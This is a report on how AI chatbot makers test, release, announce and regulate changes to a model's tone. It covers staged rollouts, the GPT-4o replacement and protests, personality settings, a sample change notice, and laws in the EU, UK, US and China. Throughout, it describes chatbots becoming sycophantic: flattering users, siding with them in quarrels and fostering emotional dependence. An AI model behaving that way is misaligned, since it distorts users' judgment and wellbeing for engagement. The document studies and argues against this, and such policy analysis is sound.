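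The choice of measure matters more than the length of the test. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply before they have acted on it. If a chatbot talks a user out of a bad investment, the user may be annoyed at first and grateful a year later, but the rating would reflect only the annoyance.

Return visits are no better as a goal. Someone who solves a problem in one conversation may stay away for a week, while someone who can't sleep without talking to the chatbot returns every night. If the goal is more daily users, the second person is the greater success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI has set such a goal. In October 2025, they write, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A team with that target has a reason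 to choose the more habit-forming version, even if nobody wants to create a habit.

Both numbers are still useful as alarms, since a sudden drop in either probably means something broke. To judge whether an update is good for people, the company could score a random sample of real conversations. Anthropic did this with conversations in which people asked for guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The company could also ask some users a week later whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. Few people would answer, but if the same kinds of people answered in both groups, the comparison would still be informative.

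### When short and long tests disagree

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising team developed a way to measure slow changes in user behavior. People gradually learn to ignore ads if the ones they see are poor. A simple A/B test can't isolate this learning, because the two groups also see different ads. So after about three months the team showed both groups the same ads, and any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. The effect was strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads there by about half over two years, even though more ads might have looked more profitable in a short test.

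Sigerson and colleagues list several tests whose results reversed:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than in the control group after three months |

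Such reversals are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time, and Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant result reversed. The workshop's participants thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting stories. But they agreed that reversals are more common when a change affects content quality, and a chatbot's tone is closer to content quality than to, say, the color of a button.

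These long tests can also miss harm, because they measured how much people used a product. A chatbot that made people dependent could score well after two weeks and even better after two years.

More often, an effect keeps its direction and changes in size. It can fade, as in a Microsoft test described in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), where a significant drop in page views in the first week had disappeared by the end of the third. It can also grow. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If such an effect follows a simple curve, as Google's ad effects roughly did, the share of it that is visible after t months is

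1 − (½)ᵗ

That gives about 5% after two days, 15% after a week, 50% after a month, 88% after three months and 98% after six.

Nobody has measured how fast dependence on a chatbot grows. If it grew at this rate, a two-day stage would miss about 95% of the effect. A company could detect a final shift of 0.03 SD with 17,400 users per group, but would need more than 8 million per group to detect the effect after two days. Some harms can't appear that early, since few people would end a friendship after two days of flattery from a chatbot.

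### Holdout groups and rollback

Holding back the change from about 1% of users for six months is the only stage that can show most of an effect that develops slowly. Such a holdout can last much longer. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) used a Facebook holdout group as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

To run a holdout, the company has to maintain an old version and withhold any improvements from the people who use it. Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, so they can't give each one a six-month holdout. If the company keeps updating everyone else, comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of all the updates but can't isolate the effect of any one. The holdout group should still get urgent safety fixes, which make the two versions more alike.

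Rollback limits the damage when a test fails. Changing the system prompt can be faster than rolling back. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 got worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the decline by changing the system prompt.

But a bad update can keep affecting users after the company restores the old version, as the experiment with X's algorithm suggests. The company should mark memories and ratings from while the update was live, so that they don't shape later conversations or train the next model. It could use Google's method of giving both groups the same version to measure how much of the effect remains.

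### A sample release plan

This plan is for a change that needs a full review at a company with a billion users. It is untested, and a smaller company would need to adjust the numbers.

| Stage | Who gets the update | Minimum time | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Nobody | 2 days | The chatbot sides with users in quarrels at least 2 points more often, or a mental health score gets detectably worse |
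| Expert testing | 15 testers | 3 days | A tester objects and no further test settles the matter |
| Volunteers | 10,000 adults | 1 week | Volunteers report a serious fault that the old version doesn't have |
| First users | 0.1% | 3 days | Complaints or automated monitoring reveal a serious new fault |
| A/B test | 1% | 4 weeks | Signs of crisis or dependence detectably increase, or users report worse results from advice |
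| Wider release | 10% | 2 weeks | The same, or a detectable harm in one age group or language |
| General release | 99%, with a 1% holdout group | 6 months | The holdout group is doing detectably better |

The head of the review team, whose name is on the plan, has to approve each expansion in writing. Any engineer on duty can pause the release without asking for permission.

Automated tests can score about 9,800 replies from each version in two days, the number needed to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 52%. Fifteen expert testers can hold 300 conversations in three days.

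Ten thousand volunteers are enough to reveal faults that affect one user in a thousand, and a week-long test includes both working days and a weekend.

Releasing the change to **0.1% of users for three days** limits an obvious failure to a million people. In April 2025, OpenAI took about two days after the full release of a GPT-4o update to recognize that it was too sycophantic.

**At this stage, 1% of users get the change for four weeks.** If 0.15% of users show signs of crisis and the monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, a company with 10 million people in each group could reliably detect a rise of about a tenth in the share of users showing signs of crisis. Four weeks gives the novelty time to fade. It also matches the length of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the attachment gap widened mostly in the final week.

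The company then releases the update to **10% of users for two weeks**. With 100 million people per group, it can now detect rises as small as about 3% and examine smaller groups of users separately. The people from the A/B test keep the update, so by the end of this stage they have used it for six weeks.

**Six months with a holdout.** By then, 98% of an effect with a one-month half-life would have appeared.

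OpenAI's August 2026 update shows why a company should write down its stop conditions in advance. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke its rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the update anyway, because its online experiments hadn't shown an increase in undesirable replies, and it promised to keep monitoring. This may have been the right decision, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But OpenAI's explanation includes no figures from the online experiments, and a small or short experiment could easily miss an increase in such rare replies. The sample plan would have stopped the update before it reached any user.

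OpenAI already uses a similar mechanism. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model must now pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely. OpenAI introduced these steps because of the model's hacking ability, but it could use the same approach for changes in tone.

### Experimenting on users

A staged release is an experiment on people, most of whom don't know they are part of it. Facebook's 2012 test with emotional posts drew criticism for this, although its measured effects were tiny. One reply is that releasing an update to everyone is also an experiment, with more subjects and no control group. This is a good argument for staging an update that the company honestly expects to be an improvement.

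It doesn't justify giving people a version the company expects to be worse. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once deliberately showed some users less relevant results to see how they would react, and Facebook's test of removing quality filters ran for at least two years. Poor search results are mostly a nuisance, but a deliberately flattering chatbot could encourage someone to stop taking medication. A company that wants to study the effects of flattery should recruit adults who agree to take part, as the academic experiments did.

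Minors shouldn't be in the early stages, because they can't give full consent and may be more sensitive to the change. But if the company tests only on adults, it won't learn how the update affects teenagers before they get it. It could begin with simulated conversations, such as the tests for users under 18 that OpenAI now publishes, which cover emotional reliance. After the adult results are in, it could release the update to a small group of teenagers whose parents have agreed. Age checks make mistakes, so some minors will still end up in the adult test.

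People in crisis present a similar problem. They can't properly weigh the risks of an untested chatbot, yet they are the people the company most needs to know about. Unless the update is meant to help them, they should stay on the old version until the last stage. If someone shows signs of a crisis that developed during the test, the company should act to protect them, perhaps by moving them back to the old version, but it must still count them in the group that got the update. Otherwise, an update that caused crises would look safe because the people it harmed would no longer be counted.

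Reversal can hurt people as well. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested that its replacement was cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or about 100,000 people, still used the old model every day. That estimate assumes 100 million daily users, which seems low for a product with over 800 million weekly users, so the true number may have been several times higher. Their distress isn't enough reason to keep a harmful version, but it should affect how the company withdraws one. Three days after release, few people will have grown attached, and the company should act at once. After a year, it could give notice and reduce the warmth gradually, unless the danger is urgent.

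### The case for releasing quickly

OpenAI argues that real use reveals problems with tone that its tests miss, and that it can then fix them quickly. Its record partly supports this. In the simulated self-harm conversations, 85.2% of replies from the May 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant followed the rules. The June version reached 96.7%, and delaying it by seven weeks would have kept people on the worse version. But a test on 1% of users also shows how 10 million people really use the model, so the argument is stronger against long private testing than against a staged release.

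Whether a staged release is worth the delay depends on how soon the company would otherwise notice a bad update. The sample plan delays an update by 52 days after expert testing. The estimates here assume that a good update helps people as much each day as a bad one hurts them, and they leave out the small numbers exposed during the tests. If a bad update would otherwise run unnoticed for a year, the plan does more good than harm when more than about one update in eight is bad. If the company would otherwise notice and reverse it within five days, more than nine in ten would have to be bad.

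Quick release makes sense for changes whose faults are obvious and easy to undo, such as too many emoji. It is much riskier for changes that could affect users' attachment or judgment, because the harm may go unnoticed. The GPT-4o update had both kinds of fault. The rollback removed the most absurd praise within days, but it may have left some of the sycophancy in place.

The plan's biggest practical problem is the pace of releases. Between May and August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default, updated it twice and replaced it. Under the sample plan, some of those versions would have been out of date before they reached everyone. A company could run the stages of successive updates in parallel, but that would make each test harder to interpret. It could also combine its riskier changes to tone into three or four releases a year and keep the fast route for repairs. That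 would put it at a disadvantage against competitors who update every month, which is probably the main reason a company wouldn't adopt such a plan alone.

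## How much do notice and user choice solve?

Instead of waiting months for test results, a company could tell users about each change and let anyone who dislikes it keep the old version or adjust the new one. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 without giving users notice or a choice, then retired the same model six months later with a little of both. The first case shows what can happen without these measures, and the second shows how much limited versions of them helped.

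### A replacement without warning

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. There was no transition period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Once an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to remove a confusing menu of models, which had left many people on GPT-4o without ever trying anything newer.

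Users protested immediately, and OpenAI relented the next day. By 12 August, all paying users could select GPT-4o again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get this option. A Plus subscription cost $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

In mid-August, OpenAI also made the replacement, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but the announcement, which BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reproduces, contained no figures. Figures would have been useful because training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic. BGR's reporter had liked the colder version. Altman wrote that the "real solution" was to let users customize ChatGPT's style much more.

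Even people who paid for GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September OpenAI began testing a system that could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to GPT-5 or a reasoning model partway through, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI had announced the plan early that month, but ChatGPT identified the active model only when asked, according to a statement by Turley that Willison quotes. The switch had a good safety reason, but it gave users less control over the model than the menu suggested, which mattered most to those who cared most about the choice.

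### Why people objected

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days starting 6 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had named the model and thought of it as an individual who could not exist in GPT-5. Others had spent months learning how to get good results from it and complained that a change without warning had damaged their business.

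Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were also more likely to include demands for rights or a say in such decisions (28% against 15%). Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced", the share was 52%. Lai reads this as a sign that taking away the choice turned private disappointment into collective protest. That is plausible, but people who talk about choice will tend to talk about rights as well, and 31 posts is a very small sample. All the posts came from 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so they can't show how common the feeling was, though they help explain why the protesters objected.

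Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. People complained about access to GPT-4o and about changes in its behavior while it was still available. They also disputed that the newer models were adequate replacements. The sample includes only people who used a hashtag for keeping the model, so it leaves out users who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care.

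The fact that people defended GPT-4o doesn't show that it was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. But the defenders may still have been right, since someone may know that a chatbot is software and find that it helps them write or get through a bad evening.

### Fifteen days' notice

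On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that newer models had better personalities and more settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because it seems to count all users, most of whom had no access to GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid for access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Those users also had to pick it from a menu, so the figure partly measures how many people bother to use menus. Still, even 2% is a small minority, and a company can't keep every version forever for its last few users.

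OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o, which is not "plenty of notice". According to its release notes, it later gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, so the model with the most attached users had the shortest warning of the three. OpenAI could fairly reply that people had known since August that GPT-4o might go. The notice did not end the protests, but it did give people time to prepare. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some tried to build their own versions.

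Software developers were in a better position. Through the API they can often choose a *pinned version*, a dated copy of a model that the company promises not to change. This protects them from unannounced changes until the company withdraws the copy. But OpenAI never released a pinned copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. It offered that version only under a name that always pointed to the latest update, and removed it four days after retiring the model in ChatGPT. As of August 2026, the newest pinned GPT-4o dated from November 2024, so anyone rebuilding a lost companion had to use an older version.

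### What users can adjust now

ChatGPT now has a default personality and six alternatives (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical). OpenAI illustrates them with replies to a user asking whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. The Efficient reply describes the user as "assuming intent from silence", while the Friendly reply is "Probably", followed by reassurance that this is "not a moral failing". Since December 2025, users have also been able to set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*.

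These settings work well for differences in taste. Someone who finds ChatGPT gushing can turn down its warmth in a few seconds, without needing agreement from users who like it. But there are three things the settings can't do.

A model's behavior can still change after a user chooses its warmth or personality settings. The "Less" warmth setting means less than the default, so if OpenAI makes the default warmer, "Less" may well become warmer too. OpenAI can also withdraw a personality, as it did with Nerdy.

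None of the four characteristics controls how readily ChatGPT agrees with the user. Users can ask for frankness in their instructions or choose Candid, which OpenAI recommends for when "sugarcoating would get in the way". But they have to suspect that ChatGPT is sugarcoating its answers before they look for either option.

A setting intended to change only style may have other effects. OpenAI says that personalities guide how ChatGPT communicates and don't change its abilities or safety rules, but in the warmth experiments an instruction about tone could also reduce accuracy.

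### What an ordinary user can find out

A user who thinks ChatGPT has seemed colder since Tuesday can check OpenAI's release notes, which record some changes of tone. An entry from 10 February 2026, for example, describes responses that are "more measured and grounded in tone". But OpenAI can be late to publish these notes. It shortened ChatGPT's thinking time on 10 January, and the first entry about it is dated 4 February. The notes can also leave out tone, as in the October entry for GPT-6, which covers the new visual format and faster answers but not how the model talks.

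Anthropic's *Release notes* for September 2026 call two new models the most advanced in the world for coding and knowledge work but don't describe their manner. However, Anthropic publishes the core instructions for its Claude apps in *System prompts*, so outsiders can compare the old and new wording. Willison did this in April 2026 and found, among other changes, a new passage that lets Claude decline to give a short answer about contested figures. The published text is only one version of the prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It omits the descriptions of Claude's tools and can't show changes that came from training.

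Users can therefore learn more about how a change should feel from OpenAI's notes, and more about what caused it from Anthropic's prompts. xAI also publishes prompts for Grok, but they don't always match the ones Grok receives. None of the three companies gives users a routine way to see how large a change was or to ask the old and new versions the same question. For example, a user can learn that replies became "more conversational" but not whether they also became more flattering.

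### Most people keep what they are given

A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson covered 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. Preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, according to Columbia Business School. If two options are equally popular, a shift of 0.68 means that about 63% of people choose an option when it is preselected, and about 37% choose it when the other option is preselected.

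Results vary widely around the average. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that many studies found no effect or even a negative one. In its own experiments, defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. So a company that interrupts people to ask them to choose should get more deliberate answers than one that puts a switch in a menu. The default could be even stronger for a ChatGPT user who never opens the settings, because that user doesn't know there is a decision to make, while participants in default experiments usually do.

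The few figures from AI products point the same way:

- Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus users used a reasoning model on a given day. Once ChatGPT began to choose for them, the shares rose to 7% and 24%, according to figures from Altman that Willison quotes. Changes in access may explain some of the rise.
- Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, though this is a share of replies, not people, and covers only one personality.
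- Amp, a company that makes a coding tool, replaced its old modes with a dial. In *Who Cares About the Model?* it reports that 69% of the dial's users never set it to anything but medium, and "almost nobody" installed the plugins that restored the old modes. Amp was defending its decision, but its customers are programmers, who are probably more comfortable with settings than most people.

Of the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited, 76% had the default feed. The most useful figure would be how many people change ChatGPT's warmth setting, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published it.

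### How much protection does a choice give?

The imaginary update described earlier makes everyone 0.03 SD more dependent and pushes 139,000 people per billion over the line. Suppose the company adds a warmth setting, and 2% of users turn warmth down and avoid the shift, 3% turn it up and get twice the shift, and 95% do nothing. The total becomes about 141,000. If nobody turned warmth up, it would be about 136,000. The setting changes the total only slightly in either case, because nearly everyone keeps the default. The total would be higher if the people closest to the line were the ones who wanted more warmth, which is quite possible, since participants in several experiments preferred flattering chatbots.

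Keeping old versions available also has drawbacks. When Altman brought back the older models, he limited GPT-4.5 to the most expensive plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. Each version a company keeps also needs its own tests and safety fixes. An old version may also be more dangerous than its replacement. A few days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Letting people keep using GPT-4o left some of them exposed to those failures. Some of the risk also falls on people other than the user.

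The case for choice is still strong. A company can't find one tone that suits both a grieving widower and a programmer with a deadline, and it shouldn't treat average test results as proof that it has. Letting users return to an older version also protects them when the company is wrong, as OpenAI was in April 2025. If many people suddenly switch back, the company gets a warning that it would never receive if it kept no old versions. Most people who like a friendly tone are probably in no danger from it, though opponents of choice sometimes treat any preference for a warmer chatbot as a symptom.

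The best policy seems to be to offer choice over style and to test the default as if nobody could change it. Users could decide how chatty or warm the chatbot is, but every option would have to meet the same standard for honesty and for conversations with people in crisis. After changing the style, the company could keep the old version available for 90 days, including to free users, unless it is unsafe. It could also show people an old and a new reply side by side and ask which they want. This would work well for length or emoji but badly for agreeableness, because people would probably choose the flattering reply.

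### What a useful notice would contain

A change notice should let a reader find out what is different, how different it is, what might have become worse and what they can do. At a minimum it needs:

- the change in observable terms, with a number from before and after, and the reason for it
- the same question answered by both versions
- whether the change came from training, the system prompt or a default
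- the tests for harm, including unfavorable results and what remains untested
- who gets the update and when
- how to keep the old version, and until what date.

Here is a notice for an invented update to an invented chatbot, Wren, which follows the release schedule in the previous section.

> Wren will sound warmer from 23 February. Many of you told us that it seemed curt, so we trained it to acknowledge how you feel more often before it answers. In our tests, it did so in 34% of replies to personal questions, up from 12%. For example, if you asked what to do about a boss who keeps moving your deadline, the old version would say, "Ask for the date in writing." The new one would say, "That sounds frustrating. Ask for the date in writing." The change might make some things worse. When we gave both versions 10,000 questions about quarrels, the new one took the user's side in 51% of replies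 and the old one in 50%, which could be chance. Accuracy on health questions did not measurably change. We don't know yet whether people will rely on Wren more after several months. The new version went to 1% of users on 12 January and 10% on 9 February. Everyone else gets it on 23 February, except 1% who will stay on the old version for six months so that we can compare. We will publish the results by 30 September, whatever they are. If you prefer the old style, you can choose "Earlier style" in Settings before 24 May, even on a free account. Both versions will get safety fixes.

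Few users would read even this much, so the app should show the first sentence and the switch, and link to the rest. The full notice would still be worth writing. If one user in 10,000 checked it, a company with a billion users would have 100,000 people looking for mistakes, including some journalists and researchers. To write the notice, the company would also have to find out the numbers that go in it.

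Notices can interfere with tests, because people who know that their chatbot is supposed to be warmer may rate it differently. Early in testing, the company could announce only that it is testing a change of tone, then publish the details before general release. It could also shorten the notice for a trivial edit, but every notice should still say what might be worse, because a company has the most reason to leave that out.

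## What do existing laws require when a model's behavior changes?

Wren's maker wrote its notice voluntarily. Several laws already apply to chatbots like Wren, and some require a company to assess a change before releasing it. It is often unclear whether a warmer tone would count as a change under these laws.

To compare these laws, suppose Wren is a general chatbot with a billion users, 100 million of them in the EU. It can search the web and remember past conversations. Its maker has trained the default model to sound warmer without adding any new capability. For each law, we need to know whether it covers Wren, what kind of change triggers a duty, what the company must do before release, and who checks that it complied.

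### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026 by designating it a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

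It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only some of its users in the EU, and that many conversations involve no search. The designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat. But the law requires companies to assess risks from a service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a related system.

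Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) went further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that a chatbot serves the same purpose as a search engine even when it answers only from what it learned in training. They also cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. At that rate, if the law covered only replies that use web search, it would apply to Wren's new tone in about half of its answers and not in the rest, although the same model writes both. That would be odd, but no court has ruled on it.

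Article 34 of the DSA requires a risk assessment every year and before a company deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks listed in the article. These include harm to minors and serious harm to people's mental well-being, so emotional dependence could count. A warmer tone is less clearly covered, because "functionality" suggests a feature such as memory or voice, and the law doesn't define "critical impact". Wren's maker could argue that it added no functionality, and that siding with users 51% of the time instead of 50% is too small a change to have a critical impact.

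If the change did qualify, the company would have to assess it and take reasonable measures against the risks. It wouldn't need anyone's permission to release the update.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires an outside auditor to examine afterward how the company identified the functionalities that needed an assessment, whether it identified them correctly and whether it assessed them properly. The auditor can demand test data, including past measurements, and access to systems and staff. The company must keep the documents supporting its assessment for at least three years. So Wren's maker couldn't ignore the question, and the auditor might reach a "negative" conclusion if its explanation were thin.

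But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit comes late. The first report is due within a year of the start of the audited period, which for ChatGPT begins around January 2027. If OpenAI made ChatGPT's default tone warmer that February, the auditor might not report on the decision until the following winter. Even a faster audit would help little if companies look for the wrong risks. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found that the assessments published in November 2025 still attributed risks mainly to "bad actors". That study was about elections and public debate, but a company with this habit would be slow to suspect a change it had made to its own model's tone.

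### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's trigger is broader. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service must carry out a new risk assessment before it makes a "significant change" to its design or operation. Ofcom, the regulator, says in its guidance that a change is more likely to be significant if it affects a large share of users or a vulnerable group such as children. A new default tone changes how a chatbot operates, and Wren's update looks significant by Ofcom's test.

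The company has to assess something much narrower, the risk of illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, so Wren's maker would have to consider whether a more validating chatbot might support a suicidal user's plan. It wouldn't have to consider whether adults might become dependent on Wren or less willing to apologize after a quarrel. Services that children are likely to use need a separate assessment, which includes some legal but harmful material, such as content that promotes eating disorders. Even this assessment is about harmful content, and a friendly reply may contain none.

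Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't apply to a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases and can't produce pornography. Wren can search the web, so the Act would probably apply to it. But a month before Ofcom's explanation, Figueiredo's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (2025) reported that Ofcom regarded chatbots such as ChatGPT as a gray area.

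Grok is an example of uneven legal coverage. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating X after reports that people were using Grok to make sexualized images of real people. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, the investigation is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before "introducing or modifying" Grok. Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

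The government has since gained the power to extend the Act to more AI services, and on 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation on how to use that power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the government will put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Ofcom could then fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the new duties would again concern illegal content. When the House of Lords debated the power in April, one speaker objected that it omitted designs that are legal but "foster emotional dependency in children", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The objection is correct, and it also applies to legal designs that foster emotional dependency in adults.

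### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act regulates Wren through the model that runs it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as it does for the largest models. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

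A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains what these duties involve, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. Each signatory gives the AI Office a *model report*, which explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The code gives the example of further post-training that materially changes what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before release. It must also generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

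Wren's maker used post-training, but this didn't change the model's capabilities. The company would have to update the report only if the new tone undermined its case on one of the risks it had assessed. The closest of these is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. An update to a chatbot with a billion users affects a large population, but nobody is pursuing a strategy when the chatbot flatters users because they like it, and flattery pushes different users toward different beliefs. The code also lists public mental health among the other risks signatories should consider. A careful company might therefore assess dependence, but it could also conclude that a slightly warmer tone poses no systemic risk.

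The AI Act separately bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies no matter how small the change to the model is, and either intending to distort behavior or actually distorting it can be enough to violate it. But the ban doesn't require testing before release, and a company that only wanted its model to sound less curt would probably not be violating it.

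### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law largely lets companies decide what "substantially modified" means. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

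Wren's maker could reasonably decide that a warmer tone isn't a substantial modification. If it published a report anyway, the report would have to include details such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That definition wouldn't cover a thousand people becoming dependent on a chatbot, because those are separate incidents. The law also lets the company publish the report on the day of release, which would leave users and researchers no time to object beforehand.

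New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows SB 53 and would treat Wren's update in much the same way.

Both states also have companion chatbot laws, which address emotional harm more directly. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts those used only for things like customer service or technical help. A general chatbot that remembers its users probably qualifies, though its maker might dispute this. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and every three hours must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. New York's law requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human.

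Neither companion law requires a fresh assessment when the chatbot changes, but a warmer tone could bring a chatbot within their scope. New York's definition includes asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. If the old Wren never did this and the new one often opens with "How are you holding up today?", its maker may have new legal duties even though it added no feature. A company could easily overlook this, since its engineers may consider the change a matter of style and not tell its lawyers.

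### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on "human-like interactive" AI services come closest to Wren's situation. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking and that offer sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots and work assistants that don't offer such interaction, so a general chatbot might or might not be covered.

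Providers have to carry out a security assessment. In the draft, the triggers for one included launching or adding human-like functions, making a major change with new technology, and reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The last trigger depends only on the number of users, and its thresholds are far lower than the EU's 45 million. But it applies when a service grows, not each time a large service changes.

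If a Chinese company made Wren's update, the case for an assessment would depend on whether warmth counts as an added function or a major change. China's rules are specifically about emotional interaction and dependence, so a regulator there could argue this more easily than one applying EU or California law. Retraining with familiar methods isn't obviously "new technology", though.

### The bills in Congress

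None of the three main proposals in the US Congress seems likely to cover a change in a model's tone. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, but a warmer version of a model already in use would probably not need approval. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A user who follows a model's flattering advice isn't a third party, although someone they quarrel with as a result might be.

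### What the laws miss

| Law | Covers a general chatbot? | Which change triggers a duty? | Duty before release | Who checks? | Would it reach a warmer default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Search, perhaps chat | A functionality likely to have a "critical impact" | Assess and reduce risks | Auditor hired by the company; the Commission | Possibly |
| UK Online Safety Act | Usually, if it searches the web | Any "significant change" | Assess illegal content and content harmful to children | Ofcom | Yes, but not for dependence in adults |
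| EU AI Act and code | Yes, if the model is large enough | One that undermines the model report | Reassess and update the report | AI Office | Probably not |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Yes, if the model is large enough | New or "substantially modified" model | Publish a report by release day | State authorities | Probably not |
| California and New York companion laws | If it can sustain a relationship | None | None tied to a change | State authorities; in California, users can also sue | Only by bringing the chatbot into scope |
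| China's human-like AI rules | If it offers sustained emotional interaction | Added functions, major technical change or user growth | Security assessment | Cyberspace authorities | Possibly |

No law in the table clearly requires Wren's maker to find out, before a billion people get the update, whether a warmer tone makes users more dependent or worsens their judgment. The DSA covers this kind of harm only when the company considers the change critical. The UK's requirement is broad enough to cover the update, but the assessment leaves out most of the harm. The companion laws address emotional harm but don't apply specifically to changes.

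### The case for a trigger based on reach

Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring an assessment when a change to default behavior reaches a very large number of people, even if the model gains no new capabilities. The existing rules for dangerous capabilities would stay, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is a risk even with few users.

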